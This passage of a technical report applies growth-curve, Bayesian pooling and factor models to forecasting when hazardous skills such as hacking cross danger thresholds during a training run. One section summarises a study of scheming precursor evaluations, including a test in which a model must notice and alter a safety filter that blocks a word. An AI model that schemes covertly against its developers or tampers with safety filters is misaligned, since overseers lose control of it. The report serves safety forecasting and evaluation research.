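A growth model is fitted to the means, variances and covariances of the scores, which statisticians call moments. With *n* checkpoints, there are 1.5*n* + 0.5*n*² moments (Geiser, 2020, *Single-Factor Longitudinal Models for Single-Indicator Data*). A model with more unknown parameters than moments has no unique solution. A linear model's parameters are two means, two variances, one covariance and a residual variance for each checkpoint. A quadratic model adds a third growth factor for the bend, with its own mean and variance and two more covariances.

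| Checkpoints | Moments | Parameters, linear | Parameters, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| 6 | 27 | 11 | 15 |

According to Preacher, a latent growth curve model needs one more checkpoint than it has growth factors, so a linear model needs three checkpoints and a quadratic model needs four. This rule still holds if the analyst assumes equal residual variances at every checkpoint.

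With two checkpoints, the linear model needs added restrictions. The binomial formula gives a developer the sampling error of each score in advance, which is information psychologists often lack. If the developer uses it to fix both residual variances, five parameters remain to be estimated from five moments, which is just enough. The fixed variances must also include fluctuation between checkpoints, or that fluctuation will be counted as differences in growth.

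Psychologists disagree about how much two measurements can show about change. In *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, a simulation with 200 cases recovered the average slope from two time points without systematic bias. Differences between individual slopes are harder to recover. A reply, *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, argues that two measurements can capture linear change very well if the tests are reliable and far enough apart. That may be right, but two measurements can't show whether the change is linear.

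Three checkpoints provide only a weak test of whether growth is linear. The linear model has one degree of freedom, which tests only whether the average score at 2 trillion tokens lies halfway between the averages at 1 and 4 trillion. The covariances and variances add no further test, because the three covariances between checkpoints exactly determine the variances and covariance of the two growth factors, and the three residual variances absorb whatever is left of the observed variances. If half the skills speed up and the other half slow down by the same amount, the averages still lie on a line and the model still fits.

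Preacher warns that a model with no spare moments fits any data perfectly, whatever process produced them, and that even with spare moments, a good fit shows only that the model is "tenable". Four checkpoints leave a linear model five spare moments, and six leave it 16, enough for a serious test. Preacher also advises concentrating the extra checkpoints where the curve should change most and covering a long enough interval, because a short stretch of an S-shaped curve looks straight. Six checkpoints between 3.9 and 4 trillion tokens would still leave 16 spare moments but would reveal almost nothing about the curve's shape.

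### Errors that persist from one checkpoint to the next

The basic model assumes that residuals are independent. This is doubtful for checkpoints from one run, because training continues from the weights of the last checkpoint. If a batch of text makes the model worse at a skill, the damage may last for many steps and still be present at the next checkpoint. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, therefore treats runs, rather than checkpoints, as the independent observations. It computes one correlation within each run, so 90 positive correlations in 90 runs count as 90 pieces of evidence, however many checkpoints each run has.

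A growth model can instead include the dependence. In a first-order autoregressive model, residuals one unit of time apart have correlation *ρ*, residuals two units apart have *ρ*², and so on. The developer should measure time in tokens or steps here, even if the growth curve measures it in doublings, because a disturbance has twice as long to fade between 2 and 4 trillion tokens as between 1 and 2 trillion.

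For checkpoints a trillion tokens apart, *ρ* is probably close to zero. It matters much more when a developer averages clusters of neighbouring checkpoints to reduce fluctuation. If adjacent checkpoints have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five of them reduces a fluctuation of 0.10 to about 0.072, compared with 0.045 if they were independent. Heineman and colleagues assumed independence when they calculated how many checkpoints a developer needs to measure fluctuation. They say their data support this assumption, but a developer whose checkpoints are closer together should check whether it holds.

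Simulations agree that ignoring the correlation leaves the estimated average slope about right but makes the variance estimates less accurate. *Multilevel Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data with Heterogeneous Autoregressive Errors* found that a model with independent errors overstated the variance of starting levels by 16.3% on average, and by more in short series with strong correlation. Kwok, West and Green, in *The impact of misspecifying the within-subject covariance structure*, found that overly simple error models usually overstated the variances of both level and slope. The variances are overstated because an error that lasts for several checkpoints looks like a lasting difference between cases.

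Simulations give conflicting results about standard errors. Kwok and colleagues found them too large, while *The effects of serial correlation on the curve-of-factors growth model* found no bias in the standard errors for average growth. *Harnessing Available Evidence in Single-Case Experimental Studies* warns that ignoring positive correlation makes them too small, probably because it concerns long series from a few individuals, where the analyst judges precision mainly from the scatter around each line. With many individuals, the spread between them already includes the persistent errors. A developer with one run and a handful of skills is closer to the situation with few individuals.

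With three checkpoints and separate residual variances, adding *ρ* would leave the model without a unique solution. It would have nine parameters and nine moments, but the only moment not needed for the other parameters concerns the average scores, which carry no information about *ρ*. Geiser notes that having enough moments is necessary but does not guarantee a solution. The developer would have to assume equal residual variances or use a value of *ρ* from a longer run. Even the correct error model may not help much, since *The performance of multilevel growth curve models* (2009) found poor estimates of the random effects under many conditions despite correct specification.

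### Disturbances that affect every skill

A change in the learning rate or the data can move all the scores at one checkpoint together. The model can allow for this with a checkpoint effect *cₜ*, which is the same for every case:

*yⱼₜ* = *aⱼ* + *bⱼxₜ* + *cₜ* + *eⱼₜ*

Leaving out the random shift that all scores share at a checkpoint makes the average growth look far more certain than it is. Suppose the developer tests 50 skills whose true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each estimated slope has an error variance of about 0.02. The average slope then appears to have a standard error of 0.025. If each checkpoint also shifts every score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, the shifts at the first and last checkpoints add an error of 0.071 to the average slope. The true standard error is therefore 0.075, three times the apparent one, and testing more skills could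 not reduce it below 0.071.

*Time-specific Errors in Growth Curve Modeling* shows that ignoring shared time-specific errors considerably inflates the false positive rate in tests of average growth, and proposes mixed-effects models that include them. *Consequences of misspecifying across-cluster time-specific residuals in multilevel latent growth curve models* finds that leaving them out also makes standard errors much too small.

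The size of the effect probably depends on what is happening in the training run. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Nishida and colleagues followed, broad categories of task fluctuated almost independently late in pretraining, so any disturbance common to all of them must have been small. Similar skills, such as several kinds of hacking, may fluctuate together more. A scheduled change like the start of midtraining could shift every skill at once, but a piecewise curve already allows for that.

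Three checkpoints are far too few to estimate how much the checkpoint effect *cₜ* varies. They give three average scores, and fitting a line to those scores uses two degrees of freedom, leaving only one to estimate the variation. If the developer gives each checkpoint its own free effect instead, the model can still compare skills with each other but can no longer estimate the average trend. The practical choice is to estimate the typical size of *cₜ* from a longer run of the same recipe and add that uncertainty to the average slope.

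### Too few cases

Cases are scarce too. The best public collection of repeated runs has ten runs per model size, and even a developer that uses skills as cases may have good tests for only 20 of them.

If the true slopes of 20 skills have a variance of 0.01, and each estimated slope has an error variance of about 0.0206, the estimated slopes should have a total variance of about 0.0306. The developer subtracts 0.0206 from the observed total to estimate the variance of the true slopes. But with only 20 skills, the estimate of the total variance has a standard error of about 0.010, which is as large as the true variance. The subtraction therefore gives a negative variance about 15% of the time.

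Software may report a negative residual variance or silently set it to zero. Preacher says that a reported residual variance of zero is likely to be this kind of error, caused by a wrong model or sometimes a small sample. Estimated correlations can also fall outside the range from −1 to 1. In an example from the same chapter, the starting level and slope have variances of 0.19 and 0.64. A covariance of 0.28 between them gives a correlation of 0.80, but a covariance of 0.38 gives an impossible 1.09, even though neither covariance looks wrong in a table.

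A slope variance of zero would be particularly damaging to the forecast. All skills would have the same growth rate in the model, so the forecast would not reflect the hazardous skill's own growth.

Bayesian priors prevent this. Before seeing the scores, the developer specifies which values are plausible, for instance that the standard deviation of slopes is positive and very unlikely to exceed 0.4. The fitted model combines this prior with the data and can't return a negative variance or a correlation above 1. With few cases, however, the prior determines much of the answer, so two developers with identical scores and different priors can get different forecasts.

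### Borrowing strength from other skills

The hazardous skill had log-odds of −2.20, −1.66 and −1.10. Its fitted slope is half the difference between the last and first scores, or 0.549 per doubling. The middle score does not affect the slope because it is the same distance from both ends. The first and last scores have error variances of 0.0556 and 0.0267, so the slope has an error variance of (0.0556 + 0.0267)/4 = 0.0206 and a standard error of 0.14, about a quarter of the slope.

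Suppose the other skills in the run average 0.70 per doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.10. As in the earlier example with similar runs, the model mixes the two, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

combined slope = (0.549/0.0206 + 0.70/0.10²) / (1/0.0206 + 1/0.10²) = 96.7/148.5 ≈ 0.65

The result has a variance of 1/148.5, or a standard deviation of 0.08. The skill's own slope gets about a third of the weight, because the spread of slopes across skills is smaller than the error in a slope estimated from three noisy scores. Statisticians call this weighting partial pooling, or borrowing strength. With more checkpoints, the estimate of the skill's own slope becomes more precise and gets more weight.

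Extrapolating from the latest score with the combined slope moves the crossing from 16 trillion tokens to about 12.9 trillion, just beyond the planned end of the run. The 0.08 is somewhat too small because it was calculated as if the average of 0.70 and the spread of 0.10 were known. A full Bayesian fit includes the uncertainty in both.

Researchers already use partial pooling to study dangerous capabilities, but not their growth. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the laboratory trial with 153 participants, analysed five tasks separately and with a model that shared information between them. The researchers chose the version that pooled across tasks and allowed participants to differ in skill, because it did best in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fit.

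*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates an ordinary benchmark comparison between two models that differ in true accuracy on three sets of questions, one of them small. Resampling the questions gave an interval from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero and so failed to show the difference. A hierarchical statistical model, which treats the three sets as related, reduces the noise from the small set.

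The nearest precedent for training curves is *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), which uses a hierarchical model to share information across related curves, including ones for translation between languages. It describes this approach as "surprisingly" unexplored until then.

### Whether a hazardous skill belongs with the others

The calculation treats the hazardous skill as a random draw from the same population as the other skills. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that before seeing the scores, the developer has no reason to expect this skill's slope to be higher or lower than any other's.

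Some evidence suggests that ordinary skills form such a population. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that skills emerged in a fairly consistent order in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights, even across model families and training data. It suggests using this order to monitor whether a new model is ahead of or behind schedule. However, the skills it studied were simple, and nobody had tried to suppress them.

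Developers often try to suppress hazardous capabilities, for instance by filtering virology texts out of the training data. Pooling a suppressed capability with ordinary ones would raise its estimated slope and make an early false alarm more likely. If a company instead adds many security exercises to its RL stage, hacking ability will probably grow faster than average during that stage, and pooling would lower its estimated slope and delay the warning.

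The three scores can show a large mismatch between the skill and the population, but not a moderate one. If the skill belongs to the population, the gap between its estimated slope and the population mean of 0.70 should have a standard deviation of √(0.0206 + 0.01), or 0.175. The actual gap is 0.15, less than one standard deviation. But the slope would fit equally well into a population with a mean of 0.40. The combined estimate would then be 0.45 and the crossing would come at about 22 trillion tokens instead of 12.9 trillion, so the developer's choice of comparison group matters more here than the three scores do.

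A better model lets filtered skills have their own average:

*bⱼ* = *γ₀* + *γ₁* × filteredⱼ + deviation

Here "filtered" is 1 for skills whose training text the developer removed and 0 for the others. Estimating *γ₁* requires several filtered skills, but they needn't all be dangerous. The developer could train two small models, one on the full data and one on the data without texts about a harmless subject, such as beekeeping, and compare how fast beekeeping skills grow in each. That experiment wouldn't show whether filtering affects large models differently, but it is much better than assuming *γ₁* = 0.

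Without such evidence, the cautious course is to give the hazardous skill a wider prior than the other skills. With a standard deviation of 0.20 instead of 0.10, its own slope gets two thirds of the weight. The developer can also report the forecast with and without borrowing. If only one of the two forecasts would trigger safeguards, the decision-maker should know that the decision depends on an assumption about the skill's population.

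### Checks for a reviewer

Anyone approving a forecast should first look at plots of the residuals against training, with one line per skill. If most lines bend the same way, the curve has the wrong shape. If nearly all the residuals at one checkpoint are positive, the model needs a checkpoint effect. Long stretches above or below zero for a single skill suggest correlated errors. The plot is almost useless for the hazardous skill alone, because its three residuals are all under 0.01 while the scores have standard errors of 0.16 to 0.24, so the close fit is mostly luck.

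The reviewer should also ask for at least one other curve shape to be fitted. *The current practice of latent growth curve modeling* (Miller, Ferrer and Ghisletta, 2025) reviewed 441 reports from psychology and related fields and found that 55.8% fitted only one shape and only 21 reports shared their code. For a training run, the alternatives should include curves that fit the data equally well but cross the threshold at very different times.

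Several common fit statistics measure how much better a model fits than a baseline, and Preacher points out that standard software uses the wrong baseline for growth models. The right baseline assumes that no case grows and that all cases share the same level. An analyst who loosens a model after seeing a poor fit should test the new version on fresh data. For example, freeing one point of a straight line will improve the fit, but the line is then no longer straight, and the improvement may only reflect noise.

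Next, the reviewer should see how the answer changes with the prior. For the invented skill, the assumed standard deviation of slopes has a large effect:

| Standard deviation of slopes | Weight on the skill's own slope | Combined slope | Crossing at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 12.2 trillion |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 12.9 trillion |
| 0.20 | 66% | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 14.2 trillion |
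| 0.40 | 89% | 0.57 ± 0.14 | 15.4 trillion |

Twenty skills could hardly distinguish the first two rows. A developer that reports only one row is hiding most of this uncertainty.

The last check is to refit the model without one checkpoint. Rosel, Puchol and colleagues (2025) turn this into a formal test in *Comparison of Latent Growth Curves*. They fit the curve to all the measurement occasions, then drop the latest ones and fit it again. They then impose the average growth from the shorter fit on the full data and test whether the fit gets significantly worse. On their data, the popular quadratic curve failed, while a curve that rises quickly and levels off kept nearly the same parameters with fewer occasions. A forecast needs this stability because the developer is always fitting the early part of a run.

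With only three checkpoints, the check is easy to pass. The hazardous skill's own slope is 0.56 without the score at 1 trillion tokens and 0.54 without the score at 4 trillion, but the standard errors are 0.25 and 0.30, so the agreement means little. The combined estimate is 0.68 in both cases. With one score missing, the other skills supply about 90% of the weight, so this estimate would stay close to 0.70 almost regardless of the hazardous skill's own slope.

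## Separating shared growth from capability-specific growth

Borrowing an average slope from other skills improves the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the hazardous skill is growing along with the others or for separate reasons. A single run can't distinguish these cases because it gives only one slope per skill. To learn whether hacking tends to speed up when programming does, the developer needs several runs in which both rates vary. The equations in this section therefore describe skill *j* in run *i* at checkpoint *t*. The runs could be small repetitions of the recipe with different seeds, plus the current run.

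### Three models of growth in several skills

Parallel growth curves make the fewest assumptions. Every skill has its own straight line in every run:

*yᵢⱼₜ* = *aᵢⱼ* + *bᵢⱼxₜ* + *eᵢⱼₜ*

As before, *y* is the log-odds of success and *x* is the number of doublings since 1 trillion tokens. The model allows all the levels *a* and slopes *b* to correlate. The correlation between two slopes measures how strongly the growth rates of two skills are related, but doesn't identify the cause. *A dual-process model for cognitive training* fits such curves to data from people who practised one task. Those who improved faster on it also tended to improve more on two of three other tasks, with correlations of 0.53 ± 0.17 and 0.43 ± 0.13.

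If each of ten skills has its own level and slope, and these 20 quantities can covary freely, the model has 210 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from ten runs.

The factor-of-curves model adds a common cause for the slopes:

*bᵢⱼ* = *μⱼ* + *λⱼGᵢ* + *sᵢⱼ*

Here *μ* is the skill's average slope over all runs. *G* is shared growth, or how much faster than usual run *i* improves in general, and the loading *λ* is how strongly skill *j* responds to it. The remainder, *s*, is capability-specific growth. The levels have an equation of the same form. The model assumes that the *s* terms of different skills are unrelated, so any covariance between two slopes comes from *G*. The variance of each slope then splits in two:

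variance of *bⱼ* = *λⱼ*² × variance of *G* + variance of *sⱼ*

Researchers on ageing have estimated this split for people. In *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, a general factor explains on average 64% of the variance in people's levels of ability but only 48% of the variance in how those abilities change. Skills that are strongly correlated at one time may therefore be less strongly correlated in how they grow.

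Several kinds of hacking may also share some growth with each other that they don't share with mathematics, and the analyst can add a second factor for this growth. *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change* does this with ten tests, letting each test's slope depend on a general factor and on a factor for its domain, such as memory or speed.

The curve-of-factors model reverses the order. It first estimates one general ability, *θ*, from all the tests at each checkpoint, then fits a growth curve to that ability:

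*yᵢⱼₜ* = *νⱼ* + *λⱼθᵢₜ* + *eᵢⱼₜ*

*θᵢₜ* = *Aᵢ* + *Bᵢxₜ* + *zᵢₜ*

The constant *ν* reflects how easy test *j* is, and *z* is a temporary disturbance in general ability. *Is age kinder to the initially more able?* uses this model for people tested at ages 79, 83 and 87, and estimates general ability from verbal fluency, memory and reasoning puzzles.

In this model, skill *j* grows by *λⱼBᵢ* per doubling. If programming has a loading of 1 and hacking a loading of 0.8, hacking grows 0.8 times as fast as programming in every run. The basic version therefore has no capability-specific slope, and if a hazardous skill sped up on its own, this would appear only as a growing residual. The model also requires the loadings to stay the same at every checkpoint, which is a form of measurement invariance. It suits developers who want a steady measure of general progress, but the factor-of-curves model is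 better for studying growth specific to one skill.

Analysts usually fit the parallel curves first. *Predictors of ageing-related decline across multiple cognitive functions* uses them as the baseline for judging simpler structures. The factor-of-curves model is a restricted version of the parallel one, so it can't fit the data more closely, but it may fit nearly as well with far fewer parameters. Ten slopes have 55 variances and covariances, which one common factor describes with ten loadings and ten specific variances (the variance of *G* is set to 1). With three skills both counts are six, so the developer needs at least four skills to test the common factor from the slopes.

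Neither factor model is a restricted version of the other. Analysts can compare them with AIC and BIC, two measures that reward close fit and penalise extra parameters. *Examining changes of adolescent physical habitus* fits both models to data on 834 people and finds that the curve-of-factors model does better on both measures.

Good fit alone is weak evidence, though. *AI Cartography* compared six structures for modelling benchmark answers from more than 4,000 finished models. The most flexible structure had a general factor plus correlated factors for individual benchmarks. It fit slightly better than a version with uncorrelated benchmark factors, scoring 0.04 rather than 0.05 on a standard measure of misfit. But on held-out answers, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the simpler version. Developers should therefore compare growth models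 on held-out scores as well as fit.

### How much shared growth narrows a forecast

Suppose the hazardous skill's slope averages 0.55 across runs of a recipe, with a variance of 0.04, of which shared growth explains 0.03. Without any information about the current run's growth, the developer's uncertainty about the slope has a standard deviation of √0.04, or 0.20. If the developer knew the run's shared growth exactly, only the capability-specific variance of 0.01 would remain, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.10.

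The invented run had log-odds of −1.10 at 4 trillion tokens. If the standard deviation of the slope is 0.20, slopes within one standard deviation of 0.55 give crossings between 11 and 35 trillion tokens. If it is 0.10, the range is 13 to 22 trillion. Knowing the shared growth also shifts the centre of the forecast. If the run's shared growth is one standard deviation (0.17) above average, the expected slope is 0.72 and the crossing comes at about 11.5 trillion tokens, just before the run ends.

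In general, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the shared part of the variance.

| Shared part of the slope's variance | Standard deviation, starting from 0.20 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 13% |
| 48% | 0.14 | 28% |
| 75% | 0.10 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 68% |

The 48% figure is for human ageing. A common factor that explains about half of the variance narrows the forecast by only a little more than a quarter.

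In practice, the developer has to estimate shared growth from the other skills. Suppose those skills have the same variances as the hazardous one and loadings of 1, and three checkpoints give each slope an error variance of 0.0206, as they did earlier. Measuring one ordinary skill then reduces the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.16, three reduce it to 0.13, and ten reduce it to 0.11. Ten therefore provide most of the available benefit. But this works only if the developer already knows the average slopes, loadings and variances from other runs, because the current run only provides an estimate of its own *G*.

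The specific variance is especially hard to estimate. *Retinal microvascular features and cognitive change in the Lothian-Birth Cohort 1936* fixed the specific slope variances of nine out of 13 cognitive tests at zero, because the estimates were negative and the model had to converge. In the fitted model, all change in those nine tests is therefore shared with other tests. If the specific variance of a hazardous skill were fixed at zero in the same way, the forecast would rule out growth specific to that skill, so the specific variance needs a prior too.

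### Why everything in one run seems connected

A developer with only one run may look for shared growth in that run's checkpoints, usually with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across checkpoints, then repeats this on the variation that remains. Even if the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, a single underlying ability may not drive all the skills.

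Scores that rise over the same period produce a large first principal component whatever their causes, as a child's height and the price of bread would over ten years, so a large first component doesn't show that the scores share a cause. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tested 54 checkpoints of an open model between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens of pretraining, and scores improved on every benchmark, though at diverging rates.

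Steady growth isn't necessary. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied the path of a network's weights, but their result applies to any large set of quantities. They considered a random walk, in which every quantity moves at each step by a random amount that averages zero. The quantities can be independent of each other.

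For a walk of *n* steps, they showed that the variance along component *k* is proportional to 1/(1 − cos(π*k*/*n*)). In a long walk this is roughly proportional to 1/*k*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, dividing by the total gives

share of component *k* = 6/(π²*k*²)

The first component explains 60.8% of the variance, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. Together they explain about 83%, even though the quantities are unrelated. When plotted, the first component also looks like real progress, because it follows half a cosine wave from one extreme to the other without reversing.

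The proof assumes many more quantities than steps. Fifty skills measured at three checkpoints meet this condition, and a walk this short puts even more of the variance in the first component. Three checkpoints give two steps, and if those are equal in size, the first component explains about 75% of the variance and the second explains the rest. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if the quantities also drift steadily, the first component of a long walk picks out the drift. Rising test scores drift in this way.

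Even with more checkpoints, unrelated series can appear to share growth. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 100 unrelated series, some of which wander while others keep returning to a fixed average. With 100 time points, the first three components seem to explain 38% of the variance. The paper's check for common factors correctly finds none only when the series have at least 600 time points, over ten times the 54 checkpoints of *ZGCM-1*.

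### Four ways to look for real shared growth

One remedy is to analyse the gains between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the scores. If the scores are independent random walks, their gains are unrelated, so the false shared component disappears. If hacking and programming still improve fastest in the same intervals, something probably connects them. The connection may only be a temporary disturbance, such as a bad checkpoint, which lowers every skill's gain in the interval before it and raises every skill's gain in the interval after it.

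Noise is a bigger problem. Between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, the hazardous skill gained 0.56 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.25. If true gains vary from one interval to the next with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 86% of the variance in measured gains is noise. A true correlation of 0.8 between two such skills would then appear as about 0.11, and the developer would need over 300 intervals to distinguish it from zero, while the invented run has two.

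The developer can also remove the trend by fitting a curve to each skill's growth and checking whether the residuals move together, which would show that the skills depart from their trends at the same time. But this discards the steady growth that matters most to the forecast, including any growth from a single cause that lifts every skill at a constant rate. A badly chosen curve can also create a false shared factor. If all the skills follow S-curves and the developer subtracts straight lines, the residuals will all bend the same way.

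Economists use a related test called cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts but some weighted difference between them stays around a fixed level. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) describes principal component analysis as applicable when series are stationary or cointegrated. The test is uninformative for skills that grow linearly, because any two straight lines have a weighted difference that stays constant.

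The covariance of slopes across seeds is the most direct evidence of shared growth. If the developer trains the recipe ten times with different seeds, scores rise in every run, but that common rise affects the average slopes and not their covariance. If hacking grows fastest in the same runs as programming, the two skills share growth in the sense that the factor-of-curves model requires. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, though. Two skills with the variances in the example and equal loadings would have slopes that correlate at 0.75, and if ten runs gave exactly that correlation, the 95% interval would still stretch from 0.23 to 0.94.

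A failed run, like the two in PolyPythias, can dominate the estimate of shared growth, because a run that falls behind on everything creates a strong common factor that may not exist among healthy runs. The estimate can also miss a real link. If better programming always brings better hacking, but neither slope varies much between seeds, the correlation between the slopes will be close to zero. Changing the recipe slightly, for instance by adding more code to the training data, would then be more informative than changing the seed.

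Finally, the developer can test whether scores on other skills help predict one skill, such as hacking. In finished runs, it can hide the hacking scores after 2 trillion tokens, predict them from the other skills' scores, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. One rising series will usually predict another fairly well, so these predictions should be more accurate than ones based only on hacking's own early trend. If they are, ordinary tests add useful information, whatever the cause.

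To learn about the cause, the developer has to withhold training text instead, as in the beekeeping experiment. If the skill still grows without texts on its subject, the growth must come from other material, unless the filter missed some texts.

### General factors across finished models

Studies of finished models repeatedly find a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for the first component in a snapshot of frontier models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but a comparison with random data supports up to three factors.

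Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models pattern-completion puzzles made of pictures. Scores on these had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result suggests that some skills are largely separate from the rest, and that benchmarks chosen for their popularity may exaggerate how much skills have in common.

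Time produces a general factor across model releases, as it does within a run. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that one component explains 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, but later models also tend to score higher on all five. Release date alone explains 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. When a straight-line trend for release date is subtracted, the first component still explains 77% of the remaining variance. This suggests a general factor beyond the trend, although a straight line may not remove the whole effect of time.

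The study also reports that the general factor explained 92% of the variance in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These figures are weak evidence of a change because they come from four benchmarks, with eight models in the first period and four in the second.

I give even less weight to another of its results. After removing the first component, the study finds mostly negative correlations between benchmarks, averaging −0.24, and interprets them as specialisation beneath the general factor. But five benchmarks with nearly equal loadings must give an average close to −0.25, because what is left after removing their common part adds up to about zero. If a developer subtracts the average growth of five skills, their specific growth could appear to trade off for the same reason.

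Model size is another possible source of the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses 4,395 models and 19 tasks to separate size from ability. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounts for 72% of the explained variance. The thesis argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. Its preferred statistical model includes size as a predictor and converts the scores to log-odds. In that model, two factors accounting for 41% and 36% of the explained variance replace the dominant one.

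However, converting to log-odds without including size gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to break up because of the change of scale rather than the allowance for size. Size does account for some of what the tasks have in common, since removing its effect lowers their average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The developer should fit growth models in both percentages and log-odds, because a common factor that appears on only one scale may come from scores bunching near their limits.

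These studies don't settle whether growth is shared across skills within a run, because they compare models that differ in size, data, budget and date, and each of these differences can raise or lower many scores together. Within a run, model size is fixed and the data often stay the same for long stretches, so the strongest known sources of a general factor are missing. The samples are also less informative than their size suggests. *AI Cartography* reports that many of the thousands of models on its leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so they are not all independent cases.

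### The order in which skills emerge

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* looks inside training runs. It follows 91 tasks in nine models, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 chain simple operations together. A task emerges at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passes a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The researchers ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs of models. (That comparison includes a tenth model.)

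Copying emerged first, followed by simple changes such as capitalizing letters, then tasks involving word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task emerged no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three before both.

A stable order is weaker evidence of shared growth than it seems. Suppose four tasks emerge on average at 10, 50, 200 and 800 billion tokens. Each could emerge up to 50% earlier or later than its average, independently of the others, without changing the order. The ranking would then reflect how hard the tasks are, not a common factor that speeds up or slows down whole runs. Even with a correlation of 0.81, someone who used a task's rank in one model to predict its rank in another would typically be wrong by about 15 places out of 91.

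The agreement also depends on how emergence is defined. If a task counts as emerged when a model reaches 80% of its own best score, the average correlation falls to 0.50, and one pair of models has only 0.08. The researchers suggest that a weak model can get close to its own low maximum early without being competent. For a hazardous skill with a fixed threshold, the earlier, higher correlation is more relevant. However, tasks that never emerged all tie for last place, which may raise the agreement.

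The study's predictions of held-out chained tasks from other tasks had an average *R*² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, but *R*² varied widely between the 26 held-out tasks. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2, it was 0.99 for translating from French to English in capitals and 0.51 for the reverse direction.

This *R*² is a squared correlation, so it measures whether two curves have a similar shape, as two rising curves often do. It can be high even when the predicted level is badly wrong. For the largest Olmo 2 model, predicting from simple tasks alone instead of all the tasks raised *R*² slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but also raised the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points. That error is far too large for forecasting when a skill will cross 50%. Chained tasks evidently develop in ways that their components alone don't capture.

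### When precursor tests fail

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports a less encouraging result about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, the group designed tests of two abilities that it expected scheming to require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one test, the model has to write an email containing a word that a safety filter blocks, so it must notice and change the filter. The group published direct tests of scheming in December 2024.

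It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test. The precursor tests predicted the scheming scores with low to medium power, depending on the analysis. The easy versions, which gave the model hints, were somewhat useful. The hard versions were neutral or misleading, probably because many depended on a single unexpected insight, and even very capable models often scored zero. Precursor scores on the hard versions were not consistently higher than scheming scores, so a warning based on them could have come after the scheming capability had already appeared.

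General capability correlated at 0.82 with the precursor scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. If the 0.41 is accurate, general capability explains about 17% of the variance in scheming scores, and knowing it exactly would narrow a prediction of those scores by only 9%. If the precursor and scheming tests had only general capability in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.34 (0.82 × 0.41). Precursor tests of this kind may therefore mostly measure what ordinary benchmarks already measure.

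The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The chained tasks contain their components by design, while Apollo Research had to guess which abilities scheming requires. Its tests also partly measure a model's inclination to scheme, which may not grow with its skills. Hacking and virology tests have less of this problem if the model is trying to succeed. Shared growth is probably most useful for a hazardous skill whose steps the developer can list and test separately, and least useful when success depends on one insight that no other test requires.

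Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using a new model's public benchmark scores to predict how much it helps people cause harm, with new human trials mainly as spot checks or when the prediction passes a limit. They have not yet tested this. They suggest that safe tasks used as proxies for harmful ones should predict results on similar tasks with an *R*² above 0.25. A proxy that only just met this standard would reduce a forecast's standard deviation by 13%. Apollo Research recommends testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible, and a 13% reduction is too small to justify relying on a proxy instead when a hazardous skill is near its threshold.

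## Testing for distinct classes of trajectory with growth mixture models

The models so far assume that growth slopes vary around one average. A skill that stays near zero for most of a run and then jumps doesn't fit that assumption, and neither does a run that fails halfway. A growth mixture model allows for such cases by assuming several hidden classes, each with its own typical curve. However, fitting one often produces multiple classes even when the data contain no distinct classes.

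### The model and what its classes could mean

The model describes the probability of a trajectory *y* as a weighted sum:

*f*(*y*) = *π₁f₁*(*y*) + *π₂f₂*(*y*) + … + *π_G f_G*(*y*)

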